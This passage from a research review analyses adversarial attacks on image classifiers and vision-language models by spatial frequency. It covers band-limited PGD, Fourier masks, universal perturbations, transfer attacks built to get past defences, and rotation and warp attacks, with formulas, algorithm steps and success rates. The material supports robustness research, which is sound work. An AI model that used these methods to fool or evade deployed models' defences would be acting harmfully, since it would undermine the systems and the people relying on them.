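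Higher-frequency attacks did more damage to a standard CIFAR-10 network, but after adversarial training, lower-frequency attacks did more damage. On the other two datasets, the standard networks were already most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training improved robustness across the spectrum without reversing that pattern. Maiya and colleagues concluded that the frequencies of adversarial examples depend on the dataset and are not inherently high or low.

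Yin and colleagues had also made a heat map for ImageNet, where a standard network was again sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. This is compatible with Maiya and colleagues' result because the map stops at 31 cycles per image, while a 224-pixel image can hold up to 112. Most of the sensitive region on the map is therefore low-frequency by Maiya and colleagues' standards.

In a second test, Maiya and colleagues deleted 90% of the 16 lowest frequencies from training images and then tested the networks on ordinary images. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting most of the 16 highest frequencies had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10.

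Maiya and colleagues shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet images, retrained the networks and still saw the same pattern in the gradients, which suggests that the small size of CIFAR-10 images doesn't explain these differences. The pattern also held for a second architecture, VGG-16. Their single-frequency attacks also perturbed other frequencies, because PGD applies its sign step after the mask. An ℓ2 attack, which has no sign step, gave similar gradient patterns.

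They also varied which frequencies the attack used during adversarial training. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, putting more of the perturbation at low frequencies generally made the network more robust but less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10, robustness first rose and then fell steeply as the perturbation shifted away from high frequencies, as one would expect if attacks on CIFAR-10 networks rely heavily on those frequencies.

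Maiya and colleagues found that training on low-frequency adversarial perturbations made networks robust to low-frequency attacks. They presented this as a contradiction of Yin and colleagues, but the two papers agree on this point. The network that Yin and colleagues trained on fog-like noise also became more robust to low-frequency waves, and failed only on fog itself.

The effect of a training method can depend on the dataset too. In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021) penalised networks for giving different outputs on an image and its low-pass version. They attacked the networks using PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, close to 8/255. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the best network kept 41% accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class selection from ImageNet, every network fell to 0%.

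Bernhard and colleagues attributed the difference to which frequencies carry the useful information. House numbers are recognisable from low frequencies, while the other two datasets spread their information across the spectrum. Adding a second penalty, for disagreement with the high-pass version, raised accuracy under attack to as much as 36% on the ImageNet selection and 12% on CIFAR-10. Each dataset had its own architecture, so the comparison between datasets is only suggestive. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) took the Fourier transform of the gradient and found that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

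### Adding an attack's frequencies step by step

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, compared architectures by filtering finished adversarial images. They kept only the lowest frequencies, then restored the higher ones step by step and measured accuracy at each stage.

As the images were restored step by step, accuracy on clean images rose to its normal level. On adversarial images, the accuracy of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 peaked at around 40% and then fell to zero. Each step restores both image detail and part of the perturbation. At first the added detail helps accuracy more than the added perturbation hurts it, but after the peak the perturbation has the larger effect.

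At the lowest frequencies, convolutional networks had nearly the same accuracy on clean and adversarial images. Three vision transformers already showed a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points there, and their accuracy on adversarial images began to fall sooner. This fits Ortega Caro and colleagues' finding that perturbations against transformers contain more low-frequency energy. Chen and colleagues saw similar curves with four attacks, including AutoAttack, and on two other datasets.

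A second experiment separated the effect of the perturbation from the effect of missing detail. Chen and colleagues combined the low frequencies of an adversarial image with the high frequencies of the clean original, so that no frequencies were missing, and then raised the cutoff between the two. A standard ResNet-18 lost most of its accuracy as the cutoff moved through the middle and high frequencies. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 lost accuracy mainly as it moved through the low and middle frequencies. The shift that Yin and colleagues saw in the spectrum of attacks therefore also appears in the attacks' effect on accuracy.

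Chen and colleagues suggest that simply filtering out the middle and high frequencies can make convolutional networks much less vulnerable, but in their results even the best cut-off left accuracy at about 40%. They also computed the perturbations against networks without a filter, so an adaptive attack could do more damage.

### Attacks confined to one band

*Same Answer, Different Representations* tested band-limited PGD attacks on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open vision-language model, using 400 multiple-choice questions about images. After each PGD step, the attack removed every frequency outside its permitted band. Because this filtering comes after the sign step, it keeps the perturbation in its band better than Maiya and colleagues' masking.

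With a budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded 79.0% of the time when restricted to low frequencies, 82.3% when restricted to high frequencies, and 81.3% with no restriction. The difference between low and high frequencies is 13 of 400 images.

This is good evidence that a low-frequency attack is enough to fool the model, but weaker evidence that the model is equally sensitive to both bands, because 8/255 is a large budget against an undefended model. If 1/255 were enough at high frequencies and 6/255 at low ones, the success rates at 8/255 could still be equal. CLIP, for example, is more sensitive to middle and high frequencies, but low-frequency attacks with a budget this large might still fool it. Repeating the comparison at several smaller budgets would show how much perturbation each band requires.

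Two further tests in the same paper also found no single decisive frequency band. Random noise changed about half of the answers whether it was low-frequency, high-frequency or unrestricted, which is surprisingly high given that rotating the images changed only 12%. As the researchers filtered out more of an image from either end of the spectrum, the model's preference for its original answer weakened gradually.

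### Correlation in brain-guided networks

If the frequencies a network relies on determine its robustness, changing those frequencies should change its robustness. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, using networks trained to resemble the human brain. In earlier work, members of the team trained image classifiers to also match their internal representations to brain scans of people looking at pictures. These brain-guided networks resisted PGD better than ordinary ones, especially when the scans came from later stages of the visual system.

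One proposed explanation was that brain guidance makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on low frequencies. Another involved the "human channel", a band from 28 to 56 cycles per image. Noise in this band severely impairs people's object recognition, while noise elsewhere has little effect.

Shao and colleagues attacked seven brain-guided networks and four controls with PGD at 4/255. The controls included networks guided by random signals or by scans matched to the wrong images. For each network, they measured the share of the perturbation's power in each octave, a band whose highest frequency is twice its lowest. They took a larger share to mean greater reliance on that band, because an attack limited in size should concentrate its power where the network is most sensitive.

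They then compared these shares with robustness using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Next they ran a training experiment, and its results are in the last column of the table.

| Band (cycles per image) | Correlation between reliance and robustness | Robustness after training towards the band |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 | Similar or slightly higher |
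| 7–14 | −0.67 | Not tested |
| 28–56 (human channel) | 0.98 | Lower |
| 56–112 | −0.81 | Not tested |

A correlation of 0.98 means that ranking the networks by their reliance on the human channel gives almost the same order as ranking them by robustness. The pattern also held for other budgets, for an ℓ2 attack and for the fast gradient sign method. But it is based on about ten networks, and the correlations are not independent, because the shares add up to 100% and a network that gains in one band must lose in another.

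### Training networks towards a band

The correlation has at least two explanations. Relying on the human channel might make a network robust, or brain guidance might produce the reliance and the robustness independently. Studying only brain-guided networks can't distinguish these explanations, because guidance changes both properties. Shao and colleagues therefore changed the reliance without using brain data.

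In 30% or 50% of the training images, the researchers randomised the phase of every wave outside a target frequency band and left the amplitudes unchanged. This destroys the visible structure outside the band, so the network has to recognise the object mainly from what remains inside it. They did not alter the test images. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on 50 ImageNet classes, with five training runs per condition. The researchers attacked them with PGD at seven perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 7/255.

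Networks trained to rely on the human channel were less robust than the baseline, and scrambling more images reduced their robustness further. The training had worked as intended, since attacks on these networks put more of their power into the human channel. Greater reliance on this band is therefore not enough to make a network robust, despite the correlation of 0.98.

Low-frequency training did slightly better, with robustness staying about the same or rising a little. Shao and colleagues tried three versions, one restricted to waves below 3.5 cycles and two with gentler cut-offs based on Gaussian blurs from earlier studies. These networks shifted much further towards low frequencies than the brain-guided ones but gained less robustness. If the shift were the main cause of the brain-guided networks' advantage, a larger shift should have produced at least as large a gain.

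The brain-guided networks relied more on both bands, so the combination might have mattered. Networks trained towards both had a frequency profile closer to that of the brain-guided networks, but were again less robust than the baseline. The team also scrambled only the human channel to test whether it was necessary. Robustness fell, but by less than when they scrambled only the waves below 3.5 cycles.

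Shao and colleagues suggest that frequency training influences which frequencies a network uses but not which features it uses. Brain-guided networks learn particular features, which may happen to lie in the human channel and at low frequencies. Consistent with this, the frequency-trained networks' representations were little or no closer to the brain scans than the baseline's. The researchers think robustness may instead come from how a network arranges its representations, because brain-guided networks group each class more tightly and separate the classes more easily.

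The results agree with those of Bernhard and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and their ImageNet selection, where a low-frequency penalty alone gave no robustness. But both teams changed only the training, and a low-frequency preference built into the architecture might work differently. Shao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fixed blurring layer at the front of a network improved robustness. They caution that such a layer also alters the gradients that white-box attacks use, so part of the improvement could come from weaker attacks.

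### What these designs can and cannot show

Filtering images tests the role of high frequencies better than that of low ones. A network can often still classify an image without its high frequencies, so researchers can see whether an attack has lost its effect. Removing low frequencies destroys much of the evidence for the correct class, as Maiya and colleagues point out, and the network may fail whether or not an attack is present. So even if blurring removes an attack's effect, this doesn't show that attacks work only through high frequencies. Swapping frequencies between clean and adversarial images keeps every frequency band in the image, but it tests only existing perturbations. A network might be just as vulnerable to other perturbations in a different band.

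Band-limited attacks search for those other perturbations, but their results depend on how researchers divide the spectrum. In a 224-pixel image, the octave from 56 to 112 cycles contains over 700 times as many waves as the range below 3.5 cycles. Giving every wave the same amplitude would therefore put nearly all of the power at high frequencies, even if the network were equally sensitive to all frequencies. Shao and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing networks with a baseline. The problem remains when researchers compare bands within one network without accounting for the number of waves in each.

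Only the training experiments test causation. They show that shifting a network's frequency profile in a particular way is not enough to reproduce the benefit of brain guidance, but the shift may still contribute when combined with the other changes that guidance brings. Testing this would require brain-guided networks whose frequency profile stays at the baseline. If they were as robust as other brain-guided networks, the shift would be a by-product.

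## Attack experiments: changing an image's frequencies

The controlled experiments used band-limited attacks to measure a network's behaviour. Other researchers designed frequency attacks to be effective. Some wanted changes that nobody would notice, while others wanted images that would fool an unfamiliar model or get past a defence. Most of these attacks date from 2019 to 2024, and researchers tested them mainly on convolutional networks that are now old. The reported success rates are therefore out of date, but the comparisons still show what an attacker gains and loses by choosing one frequency band over another.

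### From a mask to an attack

Fourier PGD, which Zhang, Luo and colleagues introduced in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness* (2024), is the plainest version of the common scheme. At each step it computes the gradient g of the loss, masks it in the frequency domain, transforms it back and takes an ordinary PGD step:

g_F = F⁻¹( M ⊙ F(g) )

x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign(g_F) ]

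F is the Fourier transform and F⁻¹ is its inverse. M is a mask with a 1 for each frequency the attack may use and a 0 for the rest, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. A mask with values between 0 and 1 would favour some frequencies without excluding the others. Other attacks use a different transform (Kouni and colleagues use a Gabor frame), replace the mask with a penalty, or apply the mask to the image instead of the gradient.

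A frequency mask and a per-pixel budget conflict. Suppose the masked gradient along a row of eight pixels is one smooth wave, positive for four pixels and negative for the next four. With a budget of 8, the sign step turns it into +8, +8, +8, +8, −8, −8, −8, −8. About 15% of this pattern's energy is at three cycles per row, a frequency absent from the original wave. Filtering the pattern again removes that frequency, but the remaining wave peaks at 9.7, which exceeds the budget.

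Fourier PGD's perturbations leak outside its frequency band. Zhang, Luo and colleagues also made a version that stays inside the band by dropping the sign and clipping operations. It scales each step so that the average change per pixel is α, but it doesn't limit the change to any single pixel, and its low-frequency perturbations are easier to see.

They ran the standard version on a MobileNet, a small convolutional network that classifies about 73% of ImageNet photographs correctly:

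| Attacked frequencies (cycles per image) | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | 68.8% |
| 0–5 | 50.6% |
| 0–15 | 17.5% |
| 15–30 | 4.8% |
| 45–60 | 5.1% |
| 75–90 | 3.0% |
| 105–120 | 6.8% |

Attacks on the four listed bands above 15 cycles reduced the network's accuracy to almost zero, and the attack on 0 to 15 cycles did somewhat less damage. Attacks on the extremes of the spectrum did much less. Accuracy was still 68.8% after an attack on the very lowest frequencies and 58.3% after one on the very highest, from 145 to 159 cycles. The band from 75 to 90 cycles contains about 11 times as many waves as the one from 0 to 15, so the attack on 0 to 15 cycles did a lot of damage with relatively few waves. Some of its effect may come from fine detail introduced by the sign step.

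Training on low frequencies alone did not protect the network against low-frequency attacks. A MobileNet trained only on waves of up to 15 cycles got 58.6% of similarly filtered images right, but 0.3% when the attack used the same band. The standard network got 17.5% right against an attack on that band. This agrees with the training experiments of Bernhard and colleagues and of Shao and colleagues.

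### Removing detail and hiding changes in it

AdvDrop (Ranjie Duan and colleagues, 2021) removes existing detail from an image, whereas most attacks add a pattern. *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as splitting the image into small blocks, applying the cosine transform to each, and dropping existing details in the frequency domain. Removing a pattern is arithmetically the same as adding its negative, so the result is still a perturbation. But a patch of clear sky has almost no detail to remove, so this kind of attack can change little there, whereas PGD can cover it with noise.

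Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, compared AdvDrop with an attack of their own that confines its changes to high frequencies. Their attack ignores the class scores and works on the network's representation of the image, the list of numbers it computes just before scoring the classes. It makes the altered image's representation less similar to that of the original, and more similar to that of the least similar image in the same batch. To keep the change hard to see, it adds a penalty:

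λ · ‖ φ(x) − φ(x′) ‖₁

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The function φ applies one level of the Haar wavelet transform, discards the fine detail and rebuilds the image from the rest. This makes φ a low-pass filter, so the penalty applies to any change that would survive blurring. One Haar level splits the spectrum roughly in half. On a 224-pixel image, the attack can therefore freely change frequencies between about 56 and 112 cycles per image, just above the "human channel".

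Luo and colleagues attacked an ImageNet ResNet-50 with full access to the model, using a budget of 8/255 for PGD. The Fréchet Inception distance in the table compares the statistics of two sets of images, and lower values mean the altered images look more like real ones. The last column is in the paper's own units.

| Attack | Success rate | Largest change to a value (0–1 scale) | Fréchet Inception distance | Change left after low-pass filter |
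|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.98% | 0.03 | 45.5 | 17.41 |
| AdvDrop | 99.76% | 0.06 | 11.3 | 5.67 |
| Luo and colleagues, no penalty | 98.56% | 0.01 | 4.6 | 1.05 |
| Luo and colleagues, with penalty | 98.01% | 0.01 | 3.9 | 0.06 |

AdvDrop's largest changes were twice as big as PGD's, yet its images scored as more natural. Luo and colleagues' penalty lowered their attack's success rate by about half a percentage point and cut the low-frequency change to a seventeenth of what it was without the penalty. They judged visibility by formulas and sample images instead of asking viewers. An older attack did better than theirs on a formula for perceived colour difference.

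The attacks' success against adversarially trained networks depended on the training method. A CIFAR-10 network trained with a method called TRADES had 84.9% accuracy on clean images. AdvDrop lowered this only to 84.4%, and the attack by Luo and colleagues lowered it to about 79%. A network trained with another method, feature scattering, was much easier to fool. AdvDrop cut its accuracy from 90.0% to 70.3%, and the attack by Luo and colleagues cut it to 60.4%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the attack by Luo and colleagues reduced a feature-scattering network's accuracy from 74.1% to 4.9%. An attack confined to high frequencies can therefore still fool some adversarially trained networks.

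*Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (2022) presents an attack that removes detail belonging to the original class while adding detail from an image of the target class.

### A visibility limit for each frequency

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a model when added to almost any image. In *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, Deng and Karam (2020) replaced the usual limit on pixel changes with a separate limit for each frequency, based on how well people see it. They divided the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and applied the cosine transform to each block, which gives 64 frequencies. For each frequency, a formula from vision research estimates the smallest change a person would notice at a viewing distance of 60 cm. They let the attack change each frequency by up to twice that estimate.

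A single frequency may change a pixel's value by only one or two grey levels if it is among those people see best, but by about 17 if it is the finest pattern. A pixel budget of 10 applies the same limit to both.

Each perturbation was computed from 10,000 ImageNet images and tested on 50,000 others. The fooling rate is the share of images whose prediction changes. Against a ResNet-50, an ordinary universal perturbation with a budget of 10/255 had a fooling rate of 84.2%. The tuned version reached 84.9% with middle frequencies alone, 91.7% with middle and high frequencies, and 93.6% with all frequencies. Middle frequencies alone had a far higher fooling rate than low or high frequencies alone. In the finished perturbations, many low-frequency values were exactly at their limit, while higher-frequency values reached theirs less often. With looser limits, the low-frequency changes would apparently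 have been larger.

The middle-and-high version also transferred best from most networks to others. When Deng and Karam computed it on a ResNet-152, it fooled four other convolutional networks 71% of the time on average, compared with 52% for the ordinary perturbation. Part of the gain may come from larger pixel changes, because changes at many frequencies can add up to more than 10 levels at one pixel. The visibility limits come from a formula, and Deng and Karam did not test them on viewers.

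### Low-frequency attacks on defended models

In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested two explanations for the success of earlier low-frequency attacks. Models might be vulnerable to low-frequency changes, or attacks might be easier to find when there are fewer options to search. They compared four masks that each kept the same number of cosine coefficients, taken from the low, middle or high frequencies or chosen at random. The low-frequency mask was more effective than the other three throughout, so the smaller search was not the reason for the earlier attacks' success.

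Their targets were the four best defences from a 2017 ImageNet competition. Each cleaned the image before passing it to adversarially trained networks: one with a trained denoiser, one with random resizing and padding, one with small rotations, shifts and zooms, and one with smoothing. Sharma and colleagues put each cleaning step in front of the same adversarially trained network. Their attack was PGD with momentum, which adds a running total of past gradients to each new one. It used the competition's budget of 16/255, and the low-frequency version kept 18% of the coefficients. These are the success rates for images made on other models:

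| Models used to make the images | Attack | Undefended target | Adversarially trained target | Same target with a cleaning step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three undefended | Unrestricted | 70% | 18% | 20–24% |
| Three undefended | Low-frequency | 65% | 46% | 43–48% |
| Three adversarially trained | Unrestricted | 19% | 13% | 6–18% |
| Three adversarially trained | Low-frequency | 62% | 60% | 54–60% |

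Sharma and colleagues concluded that the defended models were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones. This is accurate when the attacker makes the images on adversarially trained models, but when the images were made on undefended models, the defences stopped about a third of the low-frequency attacks that would otherwise have worked.

The cleaning steps did little to stop low-frequency attacks. When Sharma and colleagues made attack images using the adversarially trained network itself, both versions of the attack fooled it about 95% of the time. Adding a cleaning step reduced the unrestricted attack's success rate to between 33% and 46%, but the low-frequency attack still succeeded 75% to 94% of the time. The competition's winning denoiser had no effect on the low-frequency attack.

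Low frequencies gave no advantage when the target and the models used to make the images were all undefended. They also did not make targeted transfer attacks practical. Even with a budget of 32/255, low-frequency images made on other models made the defended networks predict a chosen class at most 5.4% of the time. Low frequencies also gave no advantage on CIFAR-10. Full-spectrum PGD at 8/255 succeeded 54.6% of the time against an adversarially trained network, and the rate fell steadily as the mask kept fewer coefficients, reaching 26.5% with 4 × 4. Sharma and colleagues suggested that such small images lack a rich enough spectrum.

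They left open whether robustness to low-frequency perturbations is inherently hard to achieve or adversarial training had just rarely included them. Maiya and colleagues later trained networks to resist these perturbations, which favours the second explanation.

In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argued that dividing the spectrum into high and low is too crude. They used wavelet packets, which keep splitting both halves of the spectrum, whereas an ordinary wavelet transform splits only the low half. They measured how closely adversarial images matched the originals in each of eight bands, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Across three datasets and four networks, the match was almost perfect in the lowest band. It was worst, at 0.65 and 0.69, in two bands that they describe as the finer parts of low-frequency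 bands.

The paper's frequency labels may be reversed. Its conclusion instead places these changes in the lower parts of high-frequency bands, which fits the scores better. A band's score should normally lie between the scores of its two halves. With the labels as the paper explains them, a band that scores 0.68 splits into halves scoring 0.90 and 0.85. With the labels reversed, its halves score 0.65 and 0.69, and the match worsens steadily from the lowest frequencies to the highest. Like other measures relative to the image's own content, this one also makes high-frequency changes look larger.

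The attack in the same paper is better evidence for low frequencies. It repeatedly makes a small random change in a chosen band and keeps the change if the target model's confidence in the right answer falls. Against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, it succeeded 95.5% of the time using only the lowest band. The two bands with the worst match had success rates of 63.7% and 82.2% on their own, and all three bands together reached 99.5%. On ImageNet, the combined attack succeeded about 99% of the time with roughly 400 queries per image. SimBA, an older query attack, had nearly the same success rate with somewhat more queries, and its changes were less than half as large in ℓ2 norm.

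### Randomising the spectrum so that attacks transfer

Long and colleagues designed the spectrum simulation attack to keep a transfer attack from relying on the peculiarities of one substitute model. Using several substitutes helps, but an attacker may not have several. The spectrum simulation attack does not confine the perturbation to any frequency band.

Long and colleagues took the gradient of the loss with respect to an image's cosine coefficients and found that models differ a lot in which frequencies matter to them. They reasoned that randomly changing the strength of each frequency would make one model behave like many. Each step of the attack works as follows:

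1. Add random noise to the current image, with a standard deviation equal to the budget.
2. Apply the cosine transform to the whole image and multiply each coefficient by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5.
3. Transform back, run the substitute model and compute the gradient.
4. Repeat this 20 times, average the gradients, and take a normal sign step within the budget.

PGD with momentum, using an Inception-v3 network as the substitute and a budget of 16/255, fooled five other convolutional networks 45% of the time on average. Adding the spectrum simulation raised this to 84%, but the new attack computed 20 gradients per step, while the baseline computed one. Another attack that also averaged over 20 samples reached 67%, and one that averaged over 30 reached 78%. Much of the improvement therefore comes from averaging.

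Another test shows that working in the frequency domain does contribute to the attack's success. When Long and colleagues applied the same kind of random changes to the pixels instead of to the frequencies, the average success rate of the version without momentum fell by 15 percentage points. Transforming the whole image also worked better than transforming small blocks, as AdvDrop does.

Their best-known result is an average success rate of 95.4% against nine defences, including JPEG compression and the winning denoiser from the 2017 competition. They generated the attack images using four models at once and added three other transfer techniques. The strongest competing combination reached 89.8% under the same conditions. When they generated the images using only Inception-v3, the full combination reached 79.3%.

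### Visibility, transfer and resistance to filtering

Changes to an image's high frequencies are the easiest to hide from people and the easiest for a defender to remove. The attack by Luo and colleagues minimises the part of the change that would survive a low-pass filter, so a defender who applies the same filter gets almost the same picture from the altered image as from the original. Such a defence need not reduce accuracy much, since the MobileNet that Zhang, Luo and colleagues retrained on waves of up to 65 cycles still scored 72.1%. But an adaptive attack could use the frequencies that the filter lets through, and PGD within that band reduced the retrained network's accuracy to 0.3%.

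Low-frequency changes survive filtering better than high-frequency ones, but they are visible. Zhang, Luo and colleagues filtered images after attacking them and found that attacks on high bands hardly affected the information a network could extract from the low frequencies, while attacks on low bands affected every band. Sharma and colleagues' low-frequency perturbations were noticeable at 16/255, although viewers could still tell what the picture showed.

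The frequency band that looks most effective therefore depends on how researchers set the budget. A pixel budget counts a visible low-frequency change and an invisible high-frequency change of the same amplitude as equal, which favours low-frequency attacks. When Deng and Karam instead limited how visible the changes could be, low-frequency attacks were much less effective than mid-frequency ones.

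Neither low-frequency nor high-frequency perturbations always transfer better. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that early work improved transfer by restricting perturbations to low frequencies. Sharma and colleagues found that this helped against defended targets, but between undefended models it reduced attack success from 70% to 65%.

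Changing only the high frequencies has limits too. Wang, Shi and Wang (2023), in *LFAA*, replaced the fine detail of 1,000 photographs with that of a picture of a bull mastiff. This changed five networks' predictions 21% to 42% of the time, but the networks predicted "bull mastiff" at most 6.1% of the time. The researchers then trained a generator to add a pattern for the target class to a blurred copy of the image, so that the attack changes both coarse and fine content. This improved targeted transfer by 3.2 to 15.5 percentage points over earlier methods.

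Few studies test whether people can see the perturbations. *Latent Transfer Attack*, whose perturbations are concentrated at the lowest frequencies, does so with a user study. It plots transfer success against how often participants failed to detect the altered images.

### Where these attacks stand in 2025 and 2026

The spectrum simulation attack is now a standard baseline for transfer attacks. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) introduces SAFER, an attack that mixes image blocks and frequency content to find the internal features a model relies on most, then disrupts them. SAFER beat the spectrum simulation attack by 11.1%, and combining the two worked even better. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) describes attacks that transform the input, including the spectrum simulation attack, as often insufficient alone but useful when combined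 with better gradient methods.

Combining attacks can also make them less successful. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) added random resizing and padding, a common way to improve transfer, to the spectrum simulation attack. Success fell by 15.6 percentage points when the substitute was an adversarially robust model and by 0.6 points when it was a standard model. Resizing caused most of the drop. One proposed explanation was that the spectrum simulation acts like a low-pass filter on the substitute, but the paper leaves the interaction unresolved.

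The older success rates are weak evidence of how well attacks work on newer architectures. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and tested them under shared settings, with a budget of 16/255 and images made on a ResNet-50. Some published methods failed to beat established baselines, which suggests that earlier comparisons had not been fair. PGD without a random start fooled the ResNet-50 99.6% of the time but a vision transformer only 7.5%. Adding momentum raised the transformer rate to 14.5%, and GRA, a much stronger gradient method, raised it to 46.3%. Long and colleagues tested no transformers, so their 84% success rate applies only to transfer among convolutional networks. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) still reports a considerable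 gap between white-box and black-box attacks.

Newer attacks are designed to use the whole spectrum. According to *Season* (2026), several earlier transfer methods treated the high-frequency part of the gradient as noise specific to one model and therefore weakened it. *Season* separates that part and directs it at background textures. According to *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment*, earlier frequency attacks targeted image classifiers and object detectors. The paper adapts the approach to the image encoders of commercial multimodal models.

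## Attack experiments: changing geometry, colour or content

Most frequency attacks keep pixel changes small, but semantic attacks usually drop that limit and rotate, warp or recolour the image. Some need no gradients, only a few random guesses, and several fool models that resist PGD. They rely on the image keeping its meaning, which researchers have rarely checked by asking people.

### Rotations and translations

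In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) attacked models using only rotations and shifts. They rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to roughly 10% of their width, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet. They filled the gaps this left with black pixels.

The attacker chooses only an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift, so a computer can try a grid of combinations. Engstrom and colleagues used 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, which gives 775 versions of each image. They compared this grid search with ten random tries and with a gradient search that ran 200 steps of PGD on the angle and shifts instead of the pixels.

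| Network | Clean accuracy | Gradient search | Worst of ten random tries | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.31% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ adversarial training | 98.65% | 81.23% | 51.18% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ adversarial training | 80.21% | 33.24% | 19.38% | 6.02% |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |

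On MNIST, training against pixel changes made the network much easier to fool with shifts and rotations. Shifts account for most of the difference. Shifts alone left the standard network at 89.80% accuracy and the adversarially trained one at 34.13%, while rotations alone left both at about 71%. On CIFAR-10, rotations lowered both networks' accuracy more than shifts did.

The gradient search did worse than ten random guesses on every network in the table. Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD on pixels reaches similar losses from any starting point. But the loss as a function of angle and shift has many low peaks and flat stretches where a gradient search gets stuck. Testing the standard CIFAR-10 network with gradients alone would have given a robust accuracy of 63% instead of 3%.

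Lost image content doesn't explain the errors. Engstrom and colleagues put each picture on a larger black canvas so that the attack cut nothing off, but the accuracy of networks trained on such pictures still dropped to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet.

Training on randomly rotated and shifted images raised accuracy against the grid to 58.90% on CIFAR-10, but only to 32.90% on ImageNet, where clean accuracy also fell by ten points. Training on the worst of ten random versions of each image raised it further, to 69.17% on CIFAR-10 and 52.76% on ImageNet. This did not lower clean accuracy on ImageNet, but it made training about six times slower. Engstrom and colleagues also classified several random versions of each test image and took a majority vote. The best combinations of training and voting reached 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

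### What a shift does to the frequencies

Shifting a row of pixels sideways, with the pixels that leave one end re-entering at the other, changes the phase of each wave in the row but not its amplitude. A shift of s pixels changes the phase by 360° × s / period, where the period is in pixels. A one-pixel shift therefore changes the phase of a wave with period 2 by 180°, which swaps its light and dark stripes, but changes the phase of a wave with period 32 by only 11.25°.

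Much of a picture's appearance depends on phase, as the zebra and cheetah photographs showed. Shifting a picture also changes its phases, but each wave's phase changes in proportion to its frequency along the direction of the shift. The waves therefore still line up with one another, and the picture looks the same in a new position.

A shift changes the phase of fine waves the most, but these waves are faint in natural images, so a shift is not mainly a high-frequency attack. If a wave has amplitude A and its phase changes by an angle φ, the difference between the old and new waves has amplitude 2A · sin(φ/2). The table applies this formula to a 32-pixel row whose amplitudes fall as 1/f, starting from 64 grey levels.

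| Cycles per row | Period | Amplitude | Size of change, 1-pixel shift | Size of change, 3-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 64 | 12.5 | 37.2 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 12.2 | 29.6 |
| 16 | 2 | 4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

A one-pixel shift changes broad and fine waves by similar amounts. A three-pixel shift, the largest allowed on CIFAR-10, changes mostly the broad ones. A low-pass filter would remove the fine part of the change and leave the broad part. A detector that used only amplitudes would not detect either shift.

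Engstrom and colleagues' shifts don't wrap around, so the black strip at the border alters some amplitudes. Rotating a picture also rotates its whole spectrum. Shifts by a fraction of a pixel require interpolation. Moving a row by half a pixel replaces each value with the average of two neighbours, which is the same low-pass filter that erased the alternating pattern in the row of eight grey pixels.

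### Smooth warps

A warp lets each part of the picture move separately. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known version, stAdv. The attack gives every pixel of the new image a displacement (Δu, Δv), which points to the location in the original where that pixel gets its value. This location usually lies between pixels, so the attack takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones. For example, a location three-tenths of the way from a pixel of value 100 to a neighbour of value 200 in the same row gives a value of 130.

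This average varies smoothly with the displacements, so the attacker can compute gradients for them and minimise

L_adv + τ · L_flow

The first term falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong class that the attacker wants. The flow term adds up, over all pairs of neighbouring pixels p and q, how differently they move:

√[ (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² ]

The constant τ sets the weight of the smoothness term, which penalises tearing and crumpling. The penalty is zero when all pixels move together, so the attack can still shift the whole image.

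stAdv produced the chosen wrong class about 99% of the time against undefended CIFAR-10 networks. The displacements were largest near the edges of objects, where moving a pixel can change its value much more than in a flat patch of sky.

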